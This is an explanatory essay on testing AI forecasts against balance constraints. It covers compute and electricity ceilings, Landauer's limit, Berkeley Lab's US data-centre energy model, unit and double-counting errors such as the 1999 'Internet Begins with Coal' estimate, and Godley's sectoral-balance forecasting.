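# Accounting Identities and Physical Limits as Checks on AI Forecasts

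## What balance constraints are and what they can rule out

A balance constraint is a condition that the quantities in a forecast must satisfy together. Chips in use cannot outnumber chips made, and data centres cannot draw more electricity than power stations generate. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe what AI systems will be able to do by some date, but they also imply amounts of chips, electricity, money and data, even when the forecaster doesn't state them. Checking these amounts can rule out some forecasts without a theory of how machines become more capable. Economists and energy analysts have used such checks for decades, but the tools for AI are newer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might progress from human-level ability to far beyond it, still lists as future work methods for predicting when investment, data, hardware and energy will reach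 their limits.

### How the test works

The analyst starts from a scenario, a description of the future definite enough to carry a date, and derives from it a required quantity, such as the electric power that its data centres would draw in 2030. Separately, the analyst estimates a ceiling, which is the largest value that quantity can reach by that date under stated assumptions. For a scenario about computation, the scenario passes the test if this inequality holds:

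required compute ≤ physically available compute

"Compute" here means an amount of computation. The gap between the two sides is the scenario's headroom.

If a scenario requires more than the ceiling allows, the scenario and the ceiling cannot both be right. The contradiction alone doesn't show which is wrong, so the analyst still has to decide which has weaker support. A ceiling that rests on one doubtful assumption may be the one to give up. Passing the check adds little support for a scenario, because a forecast well within the limits on chips and power can still fail if the software disappoints or customers lose interest.

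Most of these quantities are stocks or flows. A stock is an amount held at a moment, and a flow is an amount added or used over a period. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and that this stock had tripled within the year. The stock was therefore about 7 million at the start of the year, and the flow of new chips during the year was about 13 million. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running, because installation takes months. A scenario that needs a certain number of working chips in 2028 therefore depends on yearly sales until then and on how long installation takes.

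A scenario normally meets several ceilings, and the one it reaches first is the binding constraint. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) is a good example of this analysis for AI. Epoch AI compared the growth in computation used to train leading models, about fourfold a year, with limits on power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a large computation. It judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts) would be feasible by 2030.

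### Four kinds of constraint

An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition. For example, a company's compute equals its share of the world's compute multiplied by the world's compute. This holds whether compute grows or shrinks, so we can't forecast growth from it alone. Adding the limit that no share can exceed 100% still doesn't rule out any growth rate for the company, as long as the world total can grow just as fast.

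The identity can rule out forecasts once it is combined with an estimate of the world total. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world triples its own. Their share then grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% within five, and reaches 100% after about 5.6. The companies cannot keep quadrupling their compute past that point unless world production speeds up. All the predictive content comes from the tripling, which is an estimate about factories and budgets. According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's whole stock grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 100% after about 3.4 years.

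A physical limit is a bound set by a law of nature. The one discussed most often in computing is the minimum heat a machine must release when it erases information. Real chips release more than this minimum, and the gap is discussed below.

Capacity limits come from the factories, machines and power plants that exist now and from the time it takes to build more. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a scenario for 2028 cannot count on a factory that nobody has begun by late 2026. A company can still grow for a while by taking a larger share of what already exists. The same report cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. Companies can also substitute one input for another. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity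 use surged in 2025* reports that slow grid connections have led data-centre developers, mostly in the United States, to plan gas-fired generation on their own sites.

Limits set by policy or by people's willingness depend on decisions. Nvidia designed the H20, a slowed-down chip, to stay under US export thresholds, and in the 2025 trade negotiations President Trump denied China the more powerful B30A, according to an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Nvidia could make and ship the B30A, and a new decision could allow its sale within a day. Investors impose such limits too. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue after that. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation separately from shortages of chips or energy among the things that could break the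 trend.

### Why firm limits are usually loose

An analyst wants a ceiling that is both indisputable and close to the scenario, but these goals mostly conflict. The minimum energy of computation shows why.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the value in *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

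Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy to erase one bit, so comparing it with a chip requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes such an estimate for CMOS, the silicon technology used in nearly all present processors. It estimates that a 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors and that the number of switches rises with the square of the precision. A 16-bit operation would then take about 480 switches, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules if each switch used only Landauer's minimum. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, which is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about half a million times that minimum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* likewise gives a total gain of roughly six factors of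 ten if chip technology approaches Landauer's limit.

The minimum energy per token (a word or fragment of a word) depends heavily on how one counts bits. *Photons = Tokens* counts only the information in the output, 12 bits per token, and gets a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. The median text query to Google's Gemini used about 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. Even if that query ran to a thousand tokens, it used more than 10¹⁹ times the minimum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". That seems fair, and no AI forecast for the next decade will conflict with these limits.

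Ho and colleagues get a tighter bound by adding assumptions. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and the wires between transistors also have to charge and discharge. With both included, their central estimate is that silicon chips can become about 207 times more efficient than the H100, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. This bound is thousands of times closer to present hardware, but it covers only chips that discard the energy of each switch as heat. It doesn't apply to reversible designs, which would recover part of that energy. Those designs could in principle also get below Landauer's minimum, since it applies to erasing bits.

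Tighter ceilings for a particular year come from order books, building schedules and budgets, and people can change all of those.

### From money to capability

Tests of AI scenarios follow a chain of conversions. Money pays for wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. In a data centre, the chips draw gigawatts of power and perform FLOP at some rate per second. Over weeks or months, this adds up to a total number of FLOP, which developers turn into capability.

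If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion, contain 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. That works out to $100,000, 4.5 kilowatts and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each chip, about ten times the speed of an H100. The machine would match all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. An analyst can check any of these figures, and some are closer to a known limit than others. The cost is about a fifth of one year's AI investment at the 2026 rate. The power is more than any single US plant can supply, since the largest has a capacity of around 7 gigawatts, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Developers could link several sites with fibre-optic cable, so this limit counts against one giant site but doesn't rule out the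 9-gigawatt total.

The last link, from FLOP to capability, is an empirical relation with no identity behind it, and it shifts as software improves.

Which limit applies also depends on what the FLOP are for. Training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP for a recent leading model. Running the finished model, called inference, takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP per response, so a trillion responses take about as much computation as one training run. Training a leading model requires very many chips working together for months, so the ceilings on a single cluster apply to it. Responses can come from any data centre with spare capacity, so they are limited by the world's total stock of chips.

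Running AI models, rather than training them, probably takes most of the electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 0.31 terawatt-hours, about 0.2% of the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The training estimate excludes the experiments and abandoned models that precede a final run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI.

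### A share of the world's electricity

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calculates how much computation AI could perform with 1% of the world's electricity, as a step toward estimating how many AI systems might one day be candidates for moral consideration. Assuming world output of 30,000 terawatt-hours a year and 700-watt chips whose efficiency never improves, he gets a cap of about 10²³ FLOP per second.

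With more recent figures and the missing terms put in, the steps are these:

1. The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours in 2025. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) allows a check: coal supplied 10,476 terawatt-hours and 33.0% of the total, which implies 31,700. One percent is 318 terawatt-hours.
2. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is an average of 36.3 gigawatts.
3. An H100 draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling need power too. Epoch AI multiplies three overheads for a data centre of newer Nvidia servers, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, and gets 2.44. Each chip then accounts for about 1,700 watts, and 36.3 gigawatts supports about 21 million chips.
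4. At 989 trillion FLOP per second each, they deliver about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP per second.

The result is a fifth of Shiller's. He leaves out cooling and other overheads, and his table lists the H100 at twice the dense 16-bit speed that Ho and colleagues use.

The calculation holds six terms fixed: world generation at its 2025 level, AI's share of it at 1%, the efficiency of the H100, the overhead of 2.44, 16-bit arithmetic, and chips that run at full speed all year. The 1% share has the least support, and no law or shortage keeps AI's use below it. AI-focused data centres already used 0.49% of world generation in 2025, and the IEA's base case for 2030, 465 terawatt-hours, would be about 1.5% of the 2025 total.

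Chip efficiency matters more than any other term, and changing it alone shows how much reach a ceiling loses as it becomes firmer.

| Chip efficiency assumed | FLOP per second from 1% of world electricity | What would break the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2 × 10²² | Any better chip, including several already on sale |
| Silicon limit, central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁴ | A different kind of hardware, such as reversible chips |
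| Landauer's minimum, at 480 erasures per operation | 1 × 10²⁸ | Operations that erase fewer bits |

Shiller also suggests that, if AI were lucrative enough, power supply might grow to support between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP per second "even without much more efficient processors". On his own figures for the H100, the upper end needs about 10% of the world's electricity. With overheads and the chip's dense speed included, it needs a billion chips and 15,100 terawatt-hours a year, or 48% of the electricity the world generated in 2025. That is hard to believe any time soon. But 10²⁴ exceeds only the ceiling in the table's top row, which assumes that chips stay as they were in 2023. Shiller estimates that energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year. At that pace, the same computation would fit within 1% of 2025 output after eleven or twelve years, and the silicon limit allows the whole of that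 gain. The implausible part of the scenario is therefore the condition that processors don't become much more efficient.

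## Writing the balance without unit errors or double counting

Missing overheads and a doubled chip speed made Shiller's estimate about five times too high. Mistakes of this sort are easy to make, and an analyst can avoid most of them by writing the balance in a fixed order:

1. Choose the boundary: the places, equipment and dates that the balance covers.
2. Write the stock equation, so that the number of machines in use follows from past deliveries and retirements.
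3. Convert the stock to power, and the power to energy over a period.
4. Check that the units match, and compare the total with a figure from another source.

The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory maintains a model of American data centres that makes a good worked example. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's equations and most of its inputs.

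### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The boundary includes servers, storage, network equipment, cooling and power losses in US data centres, but excludes cryptocurrency mining. S&P Global (2026) includes mining in its count of 64.4 gigawatts of US data-centre demand in 2025, so the two sets of figures cover different loads.

The shipment figures come from the market-research firm IDC, which has only a worldwide total for custom AI chips such as Google's. The model assigns that whole total to the United States, but Google also sells time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan, so the true US number must be somewhat lower. Smith and colleagues found no data to correct this. They also treat AI servers as part of IDC's total for all servers, since adding them to it would count each one twice.

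The stock equation is an accounting identity:

stock this year = stock last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

Retirements in any year equal shipments L years earlier, where L is the service life. For AI servers the reference case sets L at five years, so the 2030 stock consists of all servers shipped from 2026 to 2030. Shipments of AI servers to the US grow from about 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030, a little under threefold. The stock grows from 4.2 million to nearly 19 million, about four and a half times. It grows faster because the 2030 stock includes five years of large shipments, while most of the shipments in the 2024 stock came from years when volumes were small.

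The next step gives each server an average power:

average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Operating power is a fraction of rated power, which is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Idle power is 20% of rated power. Utilisation is how hard a server works over the year as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues set it at 80% for training and, by 2030, at 20% for inference, because operators must own enough servers for the busiest hours. They expect training to use about a fifth of AI servers' power in 2030, so average utilisation is roughly 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. A server with four AI chips then averages just over 2 kilowatts.

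Energy for the year follows:

electricity = stock × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. The US average in the model is 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030. Buildings that house AI equipment are more efficient, at about 1.14.

The model estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%. The published shares allow a check of the 2030 figure. AI servers account for 55% of it, or 357 terawatt-hours, which averages 41 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours. Divided among 19 million servers, that is 2.1 kilowatts each, in line with the model's average for its most common servers. Dividing 649 by the PUE of 1.36 gives 477 terawatt-hours for all the computing equipment, which leaves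 172 for cooling and power losses.

### Which assumptions move the 2030 figure

Smith and colleagues change one assumption at a time, and then push all of them in the same direction.

| Case | What changes from the reference case | 2030 electricity (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing | 649 | |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
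| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power at 30% of rated power, and inference utilisation at 30% | 782 | +20.6% |
| All low values together | Also 75% utilisation in training | 521 | −19.6% |
| All high values together | Also a 5.5-year life and 85% utilisation in training | 843 | +29.9% |

In the lifetime case, servers last four years, so those bought in 2026 have retired by 2030 and the stock falls to 16 million. Purchases stay the same because Smith and colleagues assume that buyers already allow for how long the equipment lasts.

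The largest change comes from the least-measured inputs. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Industry experts then said the true level was much lower, and the new model halves the 40% figure, though nobody has supplied data to confirm either number. The only set of measurements behind idle power gave 20%. A hardware architect at a chip maker supported that figure, but some experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers alert to respond quickly. Smith and colleagues test 30%. Idle power of 50%, with every other input at its reference value, would raise AI servers' electricity use by roughly half. The extra 160 to 200 terawatt-hours, before any added cooling, would bring the total close to the 843 at the top of the range. The range therefore doesn't cover everything the experts proposed,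 and Smith and colleagues describe it as a stress test and attach no probability to it.

The model also takes forecast chip shipments as given and assumes that power stations and grids can supply the electricity. A test of a scenario should therefore treat the 649 terawatt-hours as electricity required, not as a limit on supply. The International Energy Agency, using a broadly similar method, had projected only about 430 terawatt-hours for the US in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship.

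### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and chips

A gigawatt is a rate, like litres per minute, and a gigawatt-hour is an amount, like litres. One gigawatt sustained for a year delivers 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

*Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, confused power with energy in its headline. The headline reported that chip factories with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips, would consume 54,000 gigawatts by 2030. The body of the article used "GW/year" throughout. All the large power plants in the United States have a combined capacity of roughly 1,280 gigawatts, so the headline implied that a few dozen factories would draw 42 times that much power.

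The figure came from the research firm TechInsights, whose *EUV Lithography* gives it as 54,000 gigawatt-hours a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 6.2 gigawatts, or about 100 megawatts for each of the 59 factories expected by 2030. An analyst who does this division before making any comparison will catch the mistake at once.

A unit error like this doesn't show up in percentages. Tom's Hardware also said that the factories would use 0.21% of the world's electricity, which was right because the article gave world consumption in the same wrong unit and the two errors cancelled. "Gigawatts per year" is a proper unit for how fast capacity grows. Smith and colleagues use it this way when they calculate that data centres' grid connections would have to grow by 17.4 gigawatts a year from 2024 to 2030.

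A figure in gigawatts can refer to different quantities, such as average draw or connection capacity. The reference case of 649 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 74 gigawatts. Data centres use only about half the connection capacity they request, because they keep spare equipment and allow for maintenance, so Smith and colleagues double the average to get 148 gigawatts of connections. The factor of one half is itself an estimate with little documentation. In the High Inference Energy case, electricity use rises by a fifth but connections stay at 148 gigawatts, because the same machines run harder.

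*BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that a separate chip-based model from the research firm BloombergNEF puts US data-centre demand at about 118 gigawatts by 2030. If that figure is a year-round average, it comes to 1,034 terawatt-hours over the year, well above Berkeley Lab's highest case. If it is a peak, the two models agree when data centres average 63% of their peak. An analyst has to settle whether the figure is an average or a peak before using one model to check the other.

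Chips are an unstable unit too. IDC's recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as much as half the size of its earlier ones, yet its revenue forecasts have risen substantially. Manufacturers are selling fewer units, each with more silicon and a higher price. IDC told Smith and colleagues that it in effect converts future high-end chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300, based on the number and size of the pieces of silicon inside. Multiplying the older, larger count by the power of the newer, larger chips would count the same silicon twice.

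### The internet's electricity in 1999

A balance can have consistent units and still be wrong by a large factor. TechInsights' figure of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year for one EUV machine equals 1,170 kilowatts, the maximum for current models, running for all 8,760 hours. That works as an upper bound but would be too high as an estimate of ordinary use. The best-known error in the energy accounting of computers came partly from treating maximum power as ordinary use.

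In May 1999 Mark Mills, a consultant, published the report *The Internet Begins with Coal* for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal cooperative Western Fuels Association. He and Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute summarised it in *Forbes*. They estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and the whole digital economy 13%, and expected the digital economy's share to reach half within a decade.

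Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Berkeley Lab (1999) went through Mills's estimate line by line in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, replacing his assumptions with measurements where they had them and with rougher estimates elsewhere.

| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19.2 kilowatts each, including cooling, instead of 250 |
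| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five websites per server, and 0.3 kilowatts instead of 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Measured energy per minute of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kilowatts instead of 1, and fewer hours online |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | The same two corrections |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kilowatts instead of 1 |
| Routers in local and private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kilowatts instead of 1 |
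| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | One fifth of the energy per computer |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The total fell by a factor of eight. Several of the corrections concern rated power, because electronic equipment typically draws between a third and a half of the maximum on its label. Others concern mismatched definitions. Mills based his number of mainframes on an industry count of every computer that cost more than $350,000, then gave each one the power draw of a supercomputer with about 520 processors. He also used a survey's count of websites as his count of servers, although one server can host dozens of sites.

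In the router line, Mills wrote that smaller routers drew 0.5 kilowatts each, but 8 terawatt-hours divided by a million routers and by the 8,760 hours in a year is about 0.9 kilowatts each.

Some of the replacement values were guesses, including the five websites per server, and the group called its results preliminary. But it mostly chose guesses that it expected to be too high, so the factor of eight probably understates Mills's error.

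Koomey and colleagues also objected to the boundary. People use a home computer for letters and accounts as well as for the internet, so any rule for dividing its electricity between them is arbitrary. Surveyors know the total number of computers far better than the number "associated with the Internet". A count of all office equipment must also agree with other totals, so comparing them can reveal mistakes that a count of one part would miss. The group finished such a count in June 2000 and estimated that office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity, compared with Mills's estimate of 13%.

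Mills defended his figures before a congressional committee in February 2000. He pointed out that official statistics placed more than 300 terawatt-hours of commercial electricity use in a category called "other", where he thought much of the new equipment was hidden. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, replied that nearly two-thirds of this category was an accounting correction that statisticians added to make two sets of official totals match. A remainder like this makes the totals balance, but nobody can tell from its size what equipment it represents.

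Koomey also compared the claim with national sales. Retail electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year afterwards, when the internet was spreading fastest. This is weaker evidence than the line-by-line count, since other uses could have slowed at the same time, and Koomey acknowledged that it would take several more years to prove the point from the totals. Later figures contradicted Mills. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a report written with the non-profit GridLab for regulators, puts all computing at about 6% of the world's electricity use in 2024 and US data centres at about 4.4% of the country's in 2023.

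### One project, several requests

Mills counted one server several times because it hosted several websites. Forecasters who add up requests for grid connections can similarly count one data centre several times.

A developer who wants one data centre often applies to several utilities and builds wherever the connection comes soonest or on the best terms. Applying costs little, and a project's place in the queue can decide who gets power first, so developers apply early and often. London Economics International (2025) considers this business model a cause of over-forecasting. Koomey says in Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand* that a developer may take one project to five or more utilities, and there is no public register that could be used to remove the duplicates. Utilities also don't disclose which projects enter and leave their lists, according to Wood Mackenzie's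 *US utility large-load pipelines*.

Requests in Texas rose from 48 gigawatts in 2023 to 474 gigawatts in 2026, more than five times the state's record peak demand (Stanciuc, 2026, *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many*). About a tenth of the Texas total isn't for data centres, according to Techstrong.it.

*Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 gigawatts of requests across the United States in August 2026 and expected utilities to commit to about 28% of them. The full amount is implausible. If data centres drew half of their connection capacity on average, as Smith and colleagues assume, 1,066 gigawatts would use about 4,670 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 4,100 that the entire country used in 2024.

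Judging by Wood Mackenzie's own publications, the 28% appears to be the share that had reached a certain stage by early 2026, rather than a completion rate from past projects. *US data center pipeline* (2026) gives 303 gigawatts of high-confidence commitments by utilities, which is 28% of 1,066. Connelly (2026), in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, divides nearly the same amount into 195 gigawatts with signed construction or supply agreements and 107 gigawatts in advanced discussion. The share could rise as more projects mature, since the amount in advanced discussion had recently been only 37 gigawatts. The 28% could also prove too high, because more than a third of the 303 gigawatts had no signed agreement.

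The remaining 72% includes duplicates, but also projects without land, permits or money, and some that developers may build later. Utilities learn something about this mix when they require developers to put up money. Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern US, cut its queue by nearly 40%, to about 11 gigawatts, after it demanded more collateral. In Ohio, requests to the utility AEP fell from 30 to 13 gigawatts after a new tariff for data centres, according to the consultancy E3 (2025). Such drops don't measure duplicates exactly, because a small developer with a real project may also be unable to post the money.

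Counting named projects instead of requests gives a much smaller total. Connelly found 331 gigawatts of disclosed data-centre capacity in early 2026, with 43%, or about 142 gigawatts, under active development. *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII*, a Reuters Plus article sponsored by Wood Mackenzie, reports that by the autumn the tracked total was 434 gigawatts, with 63%, or about 273 gigawatts, active. So the inflated queues are no reason to dismiss the growth.

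A balance that starts from chips avoids double counting, since a chip can run in only one building at a time. Berkeley Lab's model gets 148 gigawatts of connections for 2030 this way, less than the 195 gigawatts already under signed agreements in early 2026. Both figures can be right if part of the signed capacity opens after 2030 or if customers have reserved more than they will use. Otherwise, the shipment forecast is too low, or developers have signed for data centres they won't be able to fill.

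## From identity to forecast in macroeconomics

Like the balance of machines and electricity for data centres, the national accounts of a whole economy must balance, because every payment has a payer and a recipient. Some economists have used this fact to forecast recessions. Their successes and mistakes help show what a forecaster must add to an identity to get a prediction.

### Three balances that sum to zero

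A country's output equals the spending on it:

Y = C + I + G + X − M

Y is output (GDP), C is household consumption, I is private investment in buildings, equipment and inventories, G is government spending, and X is exports. The equation subtracts M, imports, because the other terms already include them. Private saving, S, is what households and firms have left after taxes (T) and consumption:

S = Y − T − C

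Replacing Y with the first equation and moving I to the left gives the sectoral balance identity:

S − I = (G − T) + (X − M)

The left side is the private sector's financial balance, and G − T is the government deficit. X − M is the trade balance, or the current account balance if the equations also include income and transfers from abroad.

Suppose GDP is 100. The government collects 20 in taxes and spends 19, so it has a surplus of 1. Exports are 11 and imports are 14, so the external deficit is 3. The private balance must then be −1 − 3 = −4. Households and firms receive 80 after tax and spend 84 on consumption and investment, so they must borrow or sell assets to cover the difference. The private sector as a whole cannot avoid this deficit as long as the other two balances stay the same.

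### Godley's forecast of 1999

Wynne Godley, a former head of short-term forecasting at the British Treasury, applied this identity to the United States in *Seven Unsustainable Processes* (Levy Economics Institute, 1999). The American economy had been growing for nearly eight years, and the budget was in surplus. Godley calculated that the private sector had a record deficit of 5.2% of GDP in early 1999. The budget surplus was 2.2%, so the external deficit was about 3%. Nikiforos writes in *Not All Macro Models Failed to Predict the Crisis* that the private sector had usually run a surplus of around 5% until the 1980s.

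Godley took the official plans as given and worked out what they required of the private sector. He used the April 1999 projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in which output grew by 2.0 to 2.4% a year and the budget surplus kept rising. For trade, he used consensus forecasts of growth abroad and assumed constant exchange rates. Together, these assumptions meant that the private deficit had to keep rising for six or seven years.

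The identity doesn't rule that out. Godley objected because of what the deficits would do to debt. The private sector was borrowing about 15% of its disposable income each year and already owed about 1.6 times that income. If nominal incomes grew by 4.5% a year, borrowing about 7% would have kept the ratio of debt to income steady. Godley projected that the official plans would push the ratio close to 2.5 by the end of 2008, which he considered implausible.

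Arithmetic alone doesn't rule out such a path. Borrowing that stayed at 15% of income would take the ratio to about 2.3 by the end of 2008, and the ratio would eventually level off near 3.5. To rule this out, Godley relied on the fact that the sum of government debt, private debt and net foreign wealth had stayed close to 1.7 times private disposable income since 1960. But private debt had risen within that total while foreign wealth fell, so his claim that private debt had to stop rising rested partly on judgement.

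Godley supported the argument with another calculation. Let θ be taxes as a share of GDP and μ be imports as a share of GDP. If the private balance is zero, then G + X = T + M, and therefore

Y = (G + X) / (θ + μ)

In the example above, this formula gives 30 / 0.34, or 88, while actual GDP is 100. The gap exists because private spending exceeds income. Godley found that American GDP followed the ratio roughly one for one from 1961 to 1992. After that, GDP grew by 3.3% a year, while the ratio grew by only 0.6%.

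He then ran six projections, each with a different path for private borrowing. The last column below follows from the identity.

| Projection | Average growth, 1998–2003 (%) | Unemployment, 2003 (%) | Government balance, 2003 (% of GDP) | Balance of payments, 2003 (% of GDP) | Private balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (official plans) | 2.34 | 4.8 | 2.9 | −5.8 | −8.7 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 6.0 | 1.1 | −3.9 | −5.0 |
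| 3 | 1.18 | 6.5 | 0.4 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 7.3 | −0.5 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 8.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| 6 (shares fall 40% in late 1999) | −0.10 | 9.6 | −2.9 | −2.8 | 0.1 |

Godley's claim was conditional and covered the next five to fifteen years. If private spending returned to its normal relation to income, and neither fiscal policy nor net exports compensated, the country would have a severe and unusually long recession. He wrote that his paper "makes no short-term forecast" and thought the expansion could last another year or more. He gave no probabilities for the six projections and warned readers not to take the figures as a description of 2003.

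### The official outlook and the outcome

CBO's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (July 1999) projected that growth would average 2.4% a year from 2001 through 2009. CBO doesn't try to forecast booms and recessions more than two years ahead, so its figures for later years extended past trends. Its January projections, reprinted by the Senate Budget Committee, had unemployment rising from a low 4.6% in 1999 to 5.7% in 2003.

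The expansion ended in March 2001, as the San Francisco Fed notes. The recession that followed was mild. Unemployment averaged 6.0% in 2003, the same as in Godley's second projection. But growth from 1998 to 2003 averaged close to 3% a year, faster than in any of his projections and than CBO had expected.

The government balance explains much of this. In January 2001 CBO projected a $397 billion surplus for 2004, but the government ran a $413 billion deficit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Budget*, new legislation accounted for $519 billion of the $810 billion difference. Godley had estimated that keeping the economy growing at 2.4% would require about $400 billion a year more in government spending and a 20% fall in the dollar. The fiscal response was about the size he thought necessary, though he had expected American political culture to resist it. Godley's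 colleague Zezza (2010), in *Seven unsustainable processes, again?*, argues that this response filled the gap in demand in 2001 but let household debt keep growing, which made the next crisis worse.

The Levy Institute's economists repeated the exercise in the following years. In April 2007 they put CBO's growth and spending projections into their model and found that household borrowing would have to reach 14% of GDP by 2010. They called this "wildly implausible" and expected growth to fall almost to zero, according to Schlefer's *Embracing Wynne Godley, an Economist Who Modeled the Crisis* (2013). They were right about the recession and its source but badly underestimated its depth. A year earlier, Godley had published four scenarios with average growth of 3.3%, 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.4% for 2005 to 2010. The actual average was about 0.9%. Private debt roughly followed the shape of his worst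 case, as Information Transfer Economics' *Qualitative economics done right, part 3* (2018) points out, so the error was mainly in estimating how the fall in borrowing would affect output.

### Stock-flow consistent models

Godley's projections came from a stock-flow consistent model. In such a model, every payment leaves one sector and reaches another, and each year's borrowing adds to the borrower's debt. The example above can illustrate this bookkeeping. In the first table, plus signs mark money coming in and minus signs mark money going out, all as percentages of GDP. In this example, banks lend to the private sector and hold the government's bonds, foreigners keep their earnings as bank deposits, and interest is left out.

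| Transactions in the year | Private sector | Banks | Government | Foreigners | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | +19 | | −19 | | 0 |
| Taxes | −20 | | +20 | | 0 |
| Exports | +11 | | | −11 | 0 |
| Imports | −14 | | | +14 | 0 |
| **Financial balance** | **−4** | **0** | **+1** | **+3** | **0** |
| New bank loans | +4 | −4 | | | 0 |
| Government bonds repaid | | +1 | −1 | | 0 |
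| New foreign deposits | | +3 | | −3 | 0 |
| Sum, balance plus financing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The financing rows change the balance sheets. Here assets are positive and debts are negative, and each cell shows the amount at the start and end of the year.

| Balance sheets | Private sector | Banks | Government | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | −100 → −104 | +100 → +104 | | |
| Government bonds | | +40 → +39 | −40 → −39 | |
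| Foreign deposits | | −20 → −23 | | +20 → +23 |
| Domestic deposits | +120 → +120 | −120 → −120 | | |
| Net position | +20 → +16 | 0 → 0 | −40 → −39 | +20 → +23 |

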